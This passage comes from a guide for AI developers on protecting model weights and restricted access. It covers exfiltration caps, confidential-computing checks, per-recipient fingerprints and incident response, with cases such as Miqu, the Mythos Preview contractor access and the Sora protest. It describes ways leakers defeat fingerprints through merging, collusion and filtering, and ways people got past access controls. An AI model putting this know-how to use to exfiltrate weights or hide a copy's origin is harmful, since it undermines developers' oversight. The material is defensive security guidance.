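| 16 bits per parameter | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 35 days |

The developer should plan for theft of a smaller, quantized file even if it sends only the larger one, because a thief who can run software on the machine could quantize the model before copying it.

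A cap of 1 GB a day is too loose for a three-month trial, because 90 GB could leave in that time. The right cap depends on the amount of legitimate traffic. If 200 employees each receive 10,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, they receive 8 MB of text in total. Web software wraps each piece of an answer in extra data, so the estimate should be ten times as large, or 80 MB. With a cap of 100 MB a day, a thief would need 350 days to move the 35 GB copy out. The thief could still quietly use the spare allowance, so the developer should also set an alarm for traffic that stays close to the cap without a matching number of requests.

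The cap only works where the developer controls the network, such as in its own cloud account, where the customer can't change the firewall rules. On the customer's premises, the customer's administrators run the firewall. They can lift the cap in a minute or carry the file out on a disk, so if the weights are a plain file, the cap is only a contractual duty.

With encrypted deployment, the developer can build a traffic limit into the virtual machine, and the key server will withhold the decryption key from any copy with the limit removed. The limit applies only to traffic that passes through the developer's software, so it doesn't protect weights that someone physically reads from the hardware.

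### Check that the controls work

The developer should run these checks with a dummy model, filled with an easily recognised pattern, before it sends the real weights. Most of the signals to look for come from NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, which lists what each part of such a system should log.

1. Change one file in the virtual machine and start it. The key server should refuse the key and log the reason. Do the same with the GPU's confidential mode turned off.
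2. Send the key server yesterday's proof again. It should reject it as out of date.
3. Ask an administrator with full rights over the customer's server to copy its memory and search for the dummy pattern. If the pattern turns up, the real weights would have been readable too.
4. Revoke the key while the model is running, and time how long the model keeps answering. Under a 30-minute heartbeat, it should stop within about half an hour. If it is still running the next day, the developer can only prevent restarts.
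5. Try to send 2 GB out through the web interface. The cap should cut the transfer off, and someone at the developer should get an alert.
6. Try to log in through the administration ports, which the virtual machine should block.

Once the real model is running, the developer should compare the key server's log with the customer's restart records every week. Each key release should match an explained restart, and an extra release may mean that a second copy is running. The logs should record the key's identity and the version of the rules, but never prompts, answers or the key itself, because logging those would give the customer good reason to turn the logs off.

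An outside test is worth paying for if a leak would do serious damage. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, tested a related Google system called Confidential Space. Its testers attacked the exchange with the attestation services, reviewed the virtual machine's configuration, and read the source code of the program that launches the workload. A developer could ask for the same tests, plus a day in which the testers work at the customer's server with an administrator's password.

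## Mark each copy so that a leak can be traced

A model can still leak despite a contract and encryption, so each recipient's copy needs its own fingerprint to let the developer tell whose copy leaked. The published fingerprinting methods work well against careless recipients but much less well against someone who knows the method and wants to defeat it.

### How people recognised Miqu

People outside Mistral identified Miqu within about three days, without any secret information. Its name and prompt format pointed to Mistral, but anyone can choose those, so its answers were better evidence. On 30 January 2024 an X user called Teortaxes, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, claimed to be "100% convinced" that Miqu was the model Perplexity Labs offered as Mistral Medium. Teortaxes argued that a prankster might have taught a model the standard puzzles, but not to phrase its answers identically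 to Medium's in Russian too. Test scores were consistent with this. A user quoted in Second State's *miqu-1-70b* found that Miqu came right after Mistral Medium on MT-bench, a test of conversation, and The Decoder reported that it beat Medium in some other tests.

Similar answers don't prove that two models share weights. Somebody could train a different model on thousands of Mistral Medium's answers and get much the same style, and one early tester suspected this had happened. Others thought somebody had merged several existing models. Mensch ended the speculation on 31 January by confirming the leak.

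He called the leaked file "watermarked", but didn't say whether each customer's copy had its own mark or all copies shared one. A shared mark could show only that the model was Mistral's. In *Might consider attribution*, a user asked whether the leaker had removed the mark by quantizing the model. Another user replied that Mistral had given partners a quantized copy. Nobody from Mistral explained how the mark worked.

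Mistral has not published the method or result of any trace. Mensch knew that the leaker worked for an early-access customer, but he could have learned that without a fingerprint, either because the customer admitted it or because only one customer had that version. The Miqu leak is therefore not evidence for or against the effectiveness of fingerprints.

### Secret prompts with fixed answers

A developer can train each copy to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts, with different prompts for each recipient. To trace a leak, the developer gives the suspect model all of these prompts and counts the expected answers for each recipient. The test doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works on a model running on someone else's server.

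The technique grew out of backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains hidden behaviour into a model. Yossi Adi and colleagues used it in 2018 to prove ownership of image classifiers. In early versions for language models, adding more than a few hundred prompts made the model noticeably worse. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 prompts into an 8-billion-parameter model without a significant drop in its test scores.

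Their prompts are ordinary English, because a leaker could easily filter out strings of random characters. To choose the answer, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The resulting answer makes sense, but the unmarked model would seldom give it (its average probability was 1.4%).

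They then fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a standard set of training instructions. Of 1,024 inserted prompts, 77% survived, and of 8,192, more than 60% did. Only 9% of English prompts with completely random answers survived. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues could have kept 97% of their own prompts by leaving out the steps that protect the model's general ability, but its benchmark score would have fallen from 61.1 to 58.0.

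Quantization does much less harm to fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that nearly all of its planted answers survived at 8 and 4 bits, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its fingerprints also worked after quantization. A copy as compressed as Miqu would probably still give the planted answers.

Merging is a bigger problem. It usually means averaging the weights of two related models, which dilutes anything that only one of them has learned. In FPEdit's tests, most methods lost more of their fingerprints as the share of the unmarked model rose. One method, which uses tokens that were rare in the model's training data, lost none. *CTCC* (2025) found that another method, HashChain, failed even when the marked model made up 80% of the mixture. The risk is greatest for developers who build on a public model, as Mistral did with Llama 2, because every recipient can download a related,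 unmarked model to merge with.

Recipients who collude can also find secret prompts by comparing their copies. If two copies answer a question differently, it may be a secret prompt, and the colluders can make their model refuse to answer it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore put each prompt into a random selection of copies, so that the colluders' copies agree on some secret prompts and the colluders don't notice them. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, this method could almost always identify a colluder if it used more than 2,048 prompts and put each into about 24% of the copies.

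Each copy has about 500 prompts. An innocent recipient's copy would share about 120 of them with the leaker's, so the developer has to compare everyone's scores instead of looking for a few matches. The scheme is guaranteed to find one member of a colluding group, but not the rest. Large groups are unlikely, though, because three colluders who check every question against three models triple their running costs.

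### Small changes to the weights

A developer can also hide a pattern in the weights themselves, as Yusuke Uchida and colleagues did in 2017. The tester normally needs the suspect file, the original weights, and a record of which pattern went to whom. Getting the file is easy if the leaker has posted it on a public site. If a company is secretly running the model on its own servers, the developer may need a court order to get it.

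*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this approach. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Liu and colleagues train 64 small weight changes in advance. Each recipient gets a different combination of 16 changes that encodes 16 symbols, each with four possible values. The changes have little effect until a secret trigger appears at the start of a prompt. Then they steer the router to an expert it rarely uses, and the expert it picks reveals one symbol of the code.

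The training took one to two hours on a single GPU, and making each new copy took a few seconds. Liu and colleagues made 50 copies of each of five models and read every code correctly, both by watching the router and by subtracting the original weights to see which changes remained. They recovered the whole code from only the text of the answers in 234 of 240 trials, with 128 questions per trial.

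On average, the marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy, a loss the paper describes as negligible. But one model's score on reading comprehension fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. Customers will judge the marked copy when deciding whether to buy, so the developer should rerun its own tests on that copy first.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the marks:

- **Quantization.** Subtracting the original weights still revealed every code at 3 bits, by which point some of the models were unusable.
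- **Fine-tuning.** At least 98% of the symbols remained readable through the router. The attack was light, with 300 training steps on two examples each, and a customer might train on far more.
- **Deleting experts.** Removing the least-used quarter of the experts barely affected the model, but the router then revealed only 69–77% of the symbols. Subtracting the weights still revealed all of them.
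- **Averaging several recipients' copies.** With 100 recipients, the test identified everyone in groups of up to 20. With 10,000 recipients it managed groups of five. It names nobody if the evidence is ambiguous.

The averaging test used only marked copies. If a leaker averaged one marked copy equally with an unmarked model, each change would shrink to about half its strength, which is the cut-off Liu and colleagues use for counting a change as present. A tester could lower the cut-off, but would have to show that doing so doesn't produce false matches on merged models. The method also needs a mixture-of-experts model, so it couldn't have marked Miqu, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

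Tardos codes, which are older than language models, choose each recipient's symbols at random in a way that still exposes people who combine their copies, for example by averaging them. According to *ZK-Trace* (2026), the length they need grows with the square of the number of colluders, so a code for ten colluders is about four times as long as one for five. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that image models may not have room for codes that long, and that such codes can identify colluders only after they have made the combined model.

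### Comparison with known models

A developer that didn't mark its copies can still compare the suspect model with its own, as people did by hand with Miqu. It needs its own model and either the suspect model's answers or weights. Researchers call this intrinsic fingerprinting, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make it systematic.

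Public comparison has already revealed the source of another model. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model it derived from. People recognized the source from Llama3-V's answers, and its makers eventually withdrew it.

Comparing a suspect model with the original is a good first step, because it can show that the suspect is the developer's model before anyone uses up a secret prompt. It can't identify which recipient leaked the model, though, because without a fingerprint all the copies are the same.

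| | Secret prompts | Pattern in the weights | Comparison with known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | The secret list and the suspect's answers | Usually the suspect's weights, the original weights and a record of the patterns | Its own model and the suspect's answers or weights |
| After quantization | Usually works at 4 bits | Worked at 3 bits | Worked for Miqu |
| After fine-tuning | Some prompts survive | Survived a light test | Often works |
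| After merging with another model | Often fails | Weaker, little tested | Harder as the other model's share grows |
| If recipients compare copies | Needs hundreds of shared prompts | Needs a long enough code | Makes no difference |
| Can it identify the recipient? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Leakers who try to hide the source

Most of these results come from the people who designed the methods. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) instead attacked ten published methods that identify a model from its answers. They assumed that a dishonest company had the weights, offered the model as a service, and knew how the fingerprinting method worked but not its secrets. They almost completely defeated nine methods, and usually defeated the tenth, while keeping the model useful. Odd-looking prompts are easy to filter out, and memorised answers stand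 out because the model is unusually sure of them.

This is a problem for a developer who suspects a company of secretly selling access to its model. It matters less for a leak like Miqu, because those attacks depend on controlling how the model runs. Once the file is public, the developer can run it on its own machine without the leaker's filters. A skilled leaker might still alter the weights before posting them, but there is less evidence about that. *EverTracer* (2025), which looks for text that the model has memorised, notes that nobody has systematically studied attempts to erase such text to evade a fingerprint.

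Fingerprints may still deter a recipient who could defeat them. In *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several parties train together, colluders had no reliable way to estimate their chance of getting caught. A developer should tell recipients that each copy carries a fingerprint, but not which method it uses.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose that a developer has 100 recipients and puts 10 secret prompts into each copy. Suppose also that a copy made for someone else gives the expected answer to any one of those prompts 1% of the time. The chance that an innocent recipient's list produces exactly k matches is:

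chance of k matches = C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 10. For three matches, C(10, 3) is 120, and the chance is 120 × 0.000001 × 0.932, or about 0.0112%. Adding the chances of four or more matches gives 0.0114%.

The developer has tested 100 lists, though, and any of them could match by luck. The chance that at least one innocent recipient gets three or more matches is:

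1 − (1 − 0.000114)^100 ≈ 1.1%

| Matches out of 10 | One innocent recipient | At least one of 100 innocent recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.43% | 35% |
| 3 or more | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| 4 or more | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 8 or more | Less than one in 100 trillion | Less than one in a trillion |

Eight matches are enough to identify the leaked copy. Three matches, which might be all that remains after fine-tuning, are harder to interpret. If the developer already suspected one customer, perhaps because its logs showed a large transfer, and tested only that customer's list, the probability of a coincidental match is 0.011%. If it tested every customer's list and picked the highest score, the probability is 1.1%. Neither figure is the probability that the customer is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence. Three matches from a search through 100 lists are a good reason to ask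 for the customer's logs, but not enough to accuse the customer.

Longer lists help a lot. Ten matches out of 100 prompts are much stronger evidence than three out of ten, even though a smaller share of the prompts has survived. One innocent recipient would match ten of 100 by luck about once in 13 million tests, or once in 130,000 across 100 recipients.

The 1% rate is an assumption, and the developer should measure the actual rate. Before delivery, it can run each recipient's 10 prompts on the other 99 copies. That is 99,000 tests, which would produce about 990 accidental matches if the rate is 1%. It should repeat some of these tests on fine-tuned and merged copies. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, so ten variations on one question wouldn't count as ten prompts.

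A customer's expert could object that a measured rate is not a guarantee. The scheme of Nasery, Hayase and colleagues guarantees only that an unrelated model gives the expected answer at most one time in three. At that worst-case rate, three matches out of ten are no evidence of a leak, and their formula only limits the probability of eight matches by chance to about 1.3%. The developer should use more prompts if it expects to argue the case in court.

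### From a customer to an employee

Even ten matches prove only that the leaked file came from the copy made for one customer. One of the customer's employees, a contractor, or a thief who broke into its network could have posted it. The developer also has to rule out its own staff by recording who handled each copy and when it destroyed its own last copy.

The customer's records have to do the rest. Besides the logs of file access and outgoing data that the access agreement should already require, the useful ones are:

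- who could read the weights, between which dates, with a separate login for each person, because a shared administrator password makes the rest of the records nearly worthless;
- each time someone copied the whole file, or converted it to another format or precision;
- backups, and copies made to laptops or removable disks;
- where each login came from, which helps to distinguish an employee from a thief with the employee's password.

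The customer should store these records where the people who can copy the weights can't edit them. It should also keep them for as long as the agreement requires, because a leaker may copy the file months before posting it.

A developer can narrow the search further by making a separate copy for each named person or machine. Liu and colleagues' method makes these copies easy to produce. Separate copies help when people keep their own, but not when a whole team uses one server. Each extra copy also adds another chance of a false match. In the worked example, five copies per customer would raise the chance that three matches point to the wrong copy from 1.1% to about 5.5%.

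### Keep the fingerprint usable as evidence

A customer accused of a leak will probably argue that the developer invented the secret prompts afterwards or trained the suspect model to respond to them. The developer has to prepare for this before delivering any copies.

1. Give a notary or another neutral party a sealed list of the prompts, the answers and the recipient of each copy. Publishing a hash of the list also works, because it proves later that the list hasn't changed without revealing what is on it. Get the customer to sign for the hash of the file it received.
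2. Let as few people as possible see the list. Anyone who has it could frame a customer by training that customer's prompts into another model.
3. Decide how many matches will count, and write the number down, before testing a suspect.
4. When a model leaks, download the file at once and record its address, its hash and the time. The host may remove it within hours.
5. Test a downloaded file on a machine with no network connection. On somebody else's server, use only some of the prompts and save the rest, because the operator may record every prompt and block it the next time.
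6. Ask an independent expert to repeat the test on the suspect file, the unmarked original and several other recipients' copies. The expert should report every result, including prompts that failed. An expert chosen jointly with the customer will be more convincing than one whom the developer appoints and pays, as in Mistral's older terms.

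## Control accounts when partners get hosted access

A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines has no partner copies to encrypt or fingerprint, but it still has to control who uses the model. A recipient can share a login or build a website that passes strangers' requests through the recipient's account. Recipients have reportedly done this out of curiosity and in protest, and one person published a working key by mistake.

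### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too good at attacking computers for general release. It limited access to Project Glasswing, in which chosen organisations used the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and reports around 40 additional organisations. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, estimated that thousands of people at those companies had access and called a leak nearly inevitable. The reported leak, however, came through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, not through any of the partners.

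Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on 21 April. It relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal and said members of the private forum had gained access on launch day. The group also showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, which is strong evidence of unauthorized access. The other claims depend much more on the unnamed source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

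Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its "third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It didn't name the vendor or confirm that the access had happened. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not said whether it had revoked the access.

News reports disagree on some details. In most versions the contractor's worker belonged to the forum, but Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker gave colleagues access to the model. The difference matters because colleagues, unlike strangers on a forum, may have signed the contractor's confidentiality terms. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) puts the access some days after the release rather than on the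 same day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* and SiliconANGLE both report that the group combined the worker's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. But nearly all of these articles retell Bloomberg's story, so their agreement adds little corroboration.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of what may be the same incident in its Risk Report of 14 August. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

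| | Bloomberg's source, April | Anthropic, April | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | Members of a private forum | Under investigation | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| For how long | Since launch day | Not stated | About two weeks for Mythos Preview |
| Other models | Several unreleased ones | Not stated | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| Damage | No cyberattacks | No sign of any beyond the vendor | No loss of weights or customer data |

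The Next Web's article doesn't connect the August account to Bloomberg's story, but the two probably describe the same incident. Mythos Preview had been out for exactly two weeks when Bloomberg published. If so, the "outside tip" may have been a reporter's question. Anthropic says it contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, so the 23 April reports that the group still had access were probably out of date.

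The August account doesn't mention a forum. If only contractors used the key, they exceeded their own access and nobody released the model to outsiders. So whether the case counts as an unauthorized release still depends on Bloomberg's source.

### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists seeking public attention put an interface on Hugging Face that let any visitor generate short videos with Sora, OpenAI's unreleased model, apparently by using testers' access. The group, which called itself Sora PR Puppets, said the interface stayed up for about three hours before OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists in the programme.

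In its open letter, the group objected that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, while a few would have their films screened after a competition. It also objected that testers needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. The group concluded that OpenAI wanted publicity more than criticism, but said it did not oppose AI as a tool for artists.

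OpenAI replied that it had given the artists free access and would support them through grants and events. The company released a version of Sora to the public on 9 December, so the protest brought public use forward by less than two weeks. The suspension also cut off artists who had done nothing wrong.

### The xAI key

In July 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency had published a script on GitHub containing a private key to at least 52 xAI models. GitGuardian, which had caught an earlier xAI leak, also found this one. The employee took the script down, but the key still worked afterwards.

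This was an accident, and the key may not have given access to anything that needed protecting. The newest model on the list was a version of Grok 4, which xAI had launched days before. The same mistake would have done more harm to a developer whose partners used such keys for an unreleased model, because deleting a public file doesn't remove the copies other people have made.

### Give each person an account, and close it when they leave

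When 40 engineers share a login, an extra user is hard to notice. The developer should issue an account to each named person and require the partner to ask before adding anyone. These measures wouldn't have kept out a forum that borrowed a contractor's credentials, but Anthropic would have known whose credentials they were. A shared account often shows up in the logs as one person working in two cities at once, or for 22 hours a day.

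Knowing users' names also lets a developer cut off some users and keep others. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreign nationals, though the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) notes that this included those employed inside the United States. A developer that knows only which company holds an account can't cut off just the users such an order covers. Nationality is sensitive information, so the partner should keep those records itself and tell the developer only which accounts an order affects.

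Named accounts remove testers' anonymity. This may bother artists who work under a pseudonym, or red teamers who don't want their names attached to prompts about nerve gas, for example. The developer can keep the list of names separate from the prompts and let staff match them only during an investigation.

An employee's account should be closed when they leave the job. A large partner can connect accounts to its staff directory, so that disabling an employee's login also ends their access to the model. A small partner can send the developer a list of people who have left every Friday. Keys need a separate check because they can keep working after their creator's account is closed. The government employee in the xAI case had previously worked for several of Musk's companies, and nobody has said publicly whether the key dated from that work. If it did, cancelling it when the employee left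 would have made the later mistake harmless.

Revoking a leaver's key may stop another tester's overnight experiment, so partners should name a new owner for each key before the person goes. Any request made with a leaver's account or key after their last day means this control has failed, and the developer can search for such requests automatically.

### Make a copied credential useless

An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. The earlier xAI key kept working for about two months after GitGuardian's warning. A safer system issues a new credential each time a tester logs in and lets it expire after, say, eight hours, so an old one found in a public file would no longer work.

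Binding a credential to a device helps against a tester who keeps passing on fresh credentials, while expiry does not. The tester's laptop creates a secret key inside its security chip and uses it to sign every request. The key never leaves the chip, so the credential fails on any other machine. The developer can also accept requests only from the partner's network. That would probably have blocked a public website like the Sora interface, because its requests would have come from a hosting company's servers.

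A determined tester could still relay other people's requests through the approved laptop, but that takes more effort than sharing a password, and all the traffic would come from one machine that belongs to a known person.

Testers will find device binding the most annoying of these controls. They can't switch to a home computer, and they may lose a day's work if a laptop goes missing. Automated tests need a registered server of their own. If the developer exempts everyone who complains, most accounts will soon not be bound to a device.

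A few rejected requests from unregistered devices are normal, since people forget which laptop they registered. A burst of them from one account suggests that somebody has shared its credential. If hundreds of testers produce no rejections for a month, someone has probably turned off the device check.

### Keep vendors away from models they don't need

Contractors who label data or rate answers usually need one model, so the developer should give them an environment that reaches only that model. The server should check every request and refuse it unless the person has been approved to use the model requested.

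This check is necessary because a model's address is not a secret. Employees, partners and former contractors all learn how a company names things, and their suppliers may expose those naming conventions. Tom's Hardware traces the breach at Mercor to LiteLLM, an open-source tool Mercor used, and LiteLLM's problem to one of its own suppliers. Anthropic couldn't have inspected that whole chain and could only make sure that knowing a model's address wasn't enough to use it.

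Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the Mythos case showed the weakness of access controls, which he called "a policy, not an architecture". That is true of a rule in a vendor's handbook, but a server that refuses every unapproved request is architecture, and that check seems to have been missing or broken. The August account suggests one way it can fail. If the contractors obtained a key with wider permissions than their own, the server would have accepted it. A key stored in a vendor's environment should not have wider permissions than the workers there.

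The developer also shouldn't assume that a vendor has vetted its workers well. Vendors screened the roughly 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that, after separate incidents in external test environments, the company announced new rules for third-party testers and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

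Separate environments make vendors somewhat less flexible, because a worker who moves to another project has to wait for approval. The logs should show a refusal whenever a vendor account requests a model it isn't assigned. A single refusal may be a typing error, but twenty from one account, each for a different model name, mean that someone is guessing names. If a later request gets an answer, the guess worked.

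### Limit use, and look for unfamiliar users

Usage limits work best against a leak like Sora's. If each artist can make 20 videos a day, ten protesters can offer the public 200 a day in total, which a crowd would use up within minutes. The protest would still make the news, but few people would get to use the model.

Anthropic's feedback platforms give one example of normal use. Their 50,000 users produced about 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or roughly 2,660 each, which is about eight a day. A limit of 100 a day wouldn't restrict the average worker there. Red teamers, who may send thousands of prompts in an afternoon, would need a higher limit for an agreed period. If an account reaches its limit within the first hour several days in a row, the developer should call the partner.

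The Mythos group reportedly built simple websites, so it would probably have stayed under any reasonable usage limit. Its requests wouldn't have looked suspicious either, so the developer would have needed to notice that unfamiliar people were using the accounts. Useful signs include a new device, a new country, a change in working hours, or a sudden change in a user's typing habits and languages.

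The difficulty is that honest users do these things too. Suppose that a developer has 5,000 accounts and strangers are using one of them. A check catches that account in any given week with a probability of 80%, and also flags 1% of the honest accounts:

share of alerts that are real = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1.6%

Staff would examine about 50 false alarms a week and would soon stop doing so carefully. Suppose the developer acts only if a second, unrelated check agrees, and that check also catches the shared account 80% of the time and flags 2% of honest accounts. False alarms fall to about one a week, and the proportion of alerts that are real rises to 39%. The chance of catching the shared account in one week drops from 80% to 64%, but over two weeks it is 87% if the weeks are independent.

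Combining two checks works only if they are unrelated. A tester on a business trip will trigger both a "new country" alert and an "unusual hours" alert, so a new device combined with a jump in volume is a better pair.

None of these checks requires anyone to read the prompts. They need only the account, device, network, time, model and number of requests, plus an automatic comparison of writing style if the developer uses one. Customers who worry about confidentiality should therefore find them easier to accept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that goes further by combining automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning that the company doesn't store customers' prompts and answers. A developer that keeps nothing will have less evidence to investigate after a leak, so it should at least keep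 the account records.

When an alarm stops working, the developer gets no alerts and may assume there were no incidents. For eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biology content on Anthropic's feedback platforms, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. To check that its alarms work, the developer should create an account for a fake tester, have a colleague log in to it from another country every month, and see whether anyone calls about the login.

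### Practise switching access off

According to Anthropic's August account, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of the tip. Those 90 minutes were less than 0.5% of the total exposure. Shutting off access in ten minutes would have made almost no difference, whereas an alert on the second day would have removed most of the exposure.

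A switch should also be precise enough to cut off one person, one partner or one model. OpenAI could stop the Sora interface quickly by suspending everyone, which was reasonable for an artists' programme but would be disastrous for hospitals or banks. The developer should also know which versions each partner can use. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to the older Mythos Preview after the order, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Whatever the reasons for that result, a developer should be able to predict it before cutting off access.

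In a practice run, the developer agrees on an hour with one partner, cuts off one of the partner's accounts and then all of its access, and tries every credential that should have stopped working. The partner loses an hour of testing. The usual failure is that the model still answers after the cut-off, often in a session that began earlier or through a key that nobody had listed.

### Better terms or tighter controls

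Controls can only limit what an angry tester does. Better terms might remove the tester's reason to leak access, and they are cheap. If OpenAI had 300 artists in the programme, paying each of them $2,000 would have cost $600,000. OpenAI could also have let testers criticise Sora publicly without asking permission. A company has good reason to check videos before publication, since a fake video of a politician could do harm, but it can write down what it will refuse, answer within two days, and treat a missed deadline as approval.

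There are good reasons to doubt that better terms for testers would be enough. Hundreds of artists accepted the same terms, and apparently only a small group opened their access, so the terms alone can't explain the leak. Some testers will have objections that no fee can settle, such as to how a company got its training data. Better terms also wouldn't have helped in the other two cases. The Mythos group reportedly acted out of curiosity, in a forum that existed to gather information about unreleased models, and the xAI key was exposed by mistake. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had effectively turned getting into Mythos into a contest. If he is right, a quieter announcement might have done more to prevent the unauthorized access than higher pay.

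Protesters are easier to catch than curious people, because a protest has to be public. The protesters' Sora interface lasted three hours, while the curious users' access to Mythos Preview lasted about two weeks.

When unpaid volunteers test a model that is close to release, better terms would probably prevent more unauthorized releases than device binding would, and drive away fewer testers. The developer should still set usage limits, because they do not hinder most artists. For a model that can write working cyberattacks, three hours of public access could be too long, so the controls have to come first, with fair terms added. In either case, the developer should not choose only contented testers, since people who complain are often the ones who find the faults. Before the programme opens, the developer could show the terms to a few of its most critical testers and ask what complaints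 they would put in an open letter.

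## Respond after a release: takedown, acknowledgement and what follows

Taking a model down might work only for a short time after its release. Suppose one in a hundred downloaders would upload the file elsewhere if it disappeared. The chance that at least one such person has a copy is about 10% after 10 downloads, 39% after 50 and 87% after 200.

### The first day

Different people can work on steps 2 and 3 at the same time, and nobody should wait for certainty about who leaked the model.

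1. **Confirm that the model is yours.** An engineer can compare the file's vocabulary, number of layers and layer sizes with the developer's own in a few minutes, and then compare answers to ordinary prompts. If these match, treat the model as yours until someone shows otherwise.
2. **Cut remaining access.** Suspend accounts instead of deleting them, because deletion may also destroy their logs. For weights, stop further deliveries and withhold any decryption keys that the suspected recipient still needs.
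3. **Preserve evidence.** Save the uploader's page, account name and comments as well as the file. Ask the host to keep its records of the uploader before sending a takedown request, or in the same message, since an uploader who sees the request may close the account.
4. **Question the recipient.** Telephone a named person in its security or legal department, because the leaker may read the project's shared mailbox. Ask for the access logs first and an explanation later. If several recipients could be responsible, ask them all the same questions.
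5. **Judge the harm.** Work out what people can do with this file that they couldn't do yesterday, and roughly how many have it. An old model on one obscure page is a different problem from a new one on a busy torrent.
6. **Choose a public position.** Let one person speak for the company. That person can say whether the file is genuine and whether it exposes any customer's data, and should leave licences and blame to the lawyers.
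7. **Notify authorities.** Legal deadlines usually run from when the company became aware of the incident, so write down that time at step 1.

### Meta tried to remove LLaMA

Meta sent at least two takedown notices. The first went to Hugging Face and is dated 6 March 2023, three days after the torrent appeared on 4chan, according to Hugging Face's public log, *Takedown notices*. The file listing in *takedown-notices* shows that the entry is 161 bytes, which leaves room for only a couple of web addresses.

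Hugging Face staff flagged at least two pages over Meta's request and invited both sides to comment publicly. One was a repository whose owner replied that it was "merely a dataset dump" and named two other repositories where investigators, or anyone else looking for the model, might find LLaMA. The other was a Hugging Face Space, a page that runs a program for visitors. Both flags linked to a discussion on a third page, ricecake/LLaMA, but a user complained that the link was dead, so somebody had probably taken that page down.

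Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one flagged repository was offline and that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had warned users not to upload the weights. Vice said the repository was on GitHub, but the notice it quoted matches the wording of Hugging Face's flags.

GitHub received its notice on 20 March from OpSec Online, which was acting for Meta (2023). OpSec named one repository, llama-dl, which offered a script for downloading the weights. GitHub users had made forks of it, which are copies that the site links to the original. OpSec said it had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that most or all infringed as much as the original, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

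That was a large result for one letter, but it came 17 days after the leak. It removed convenient ways of getting the model but left the torrents running. Meta also defended its policy of sharing models with researchers in a statement to CyberScoop. In July 2023 it released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Somebody posted a draft reply to Meta's notice on GitHub. A chatbot apparently wrote it, since the page begins with an instruction to draft a reply. The draft argued that nobody can own copyright in LLaMA, partly because weights are functional, which matches Henderson and Lemley's argument. It also wrongly assumed that text anyone can read online is necessarily in the public domain. The name and address were still blank, and nobody is known to have filed the reply.

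### Mistral acknowledged Miqu and left it online

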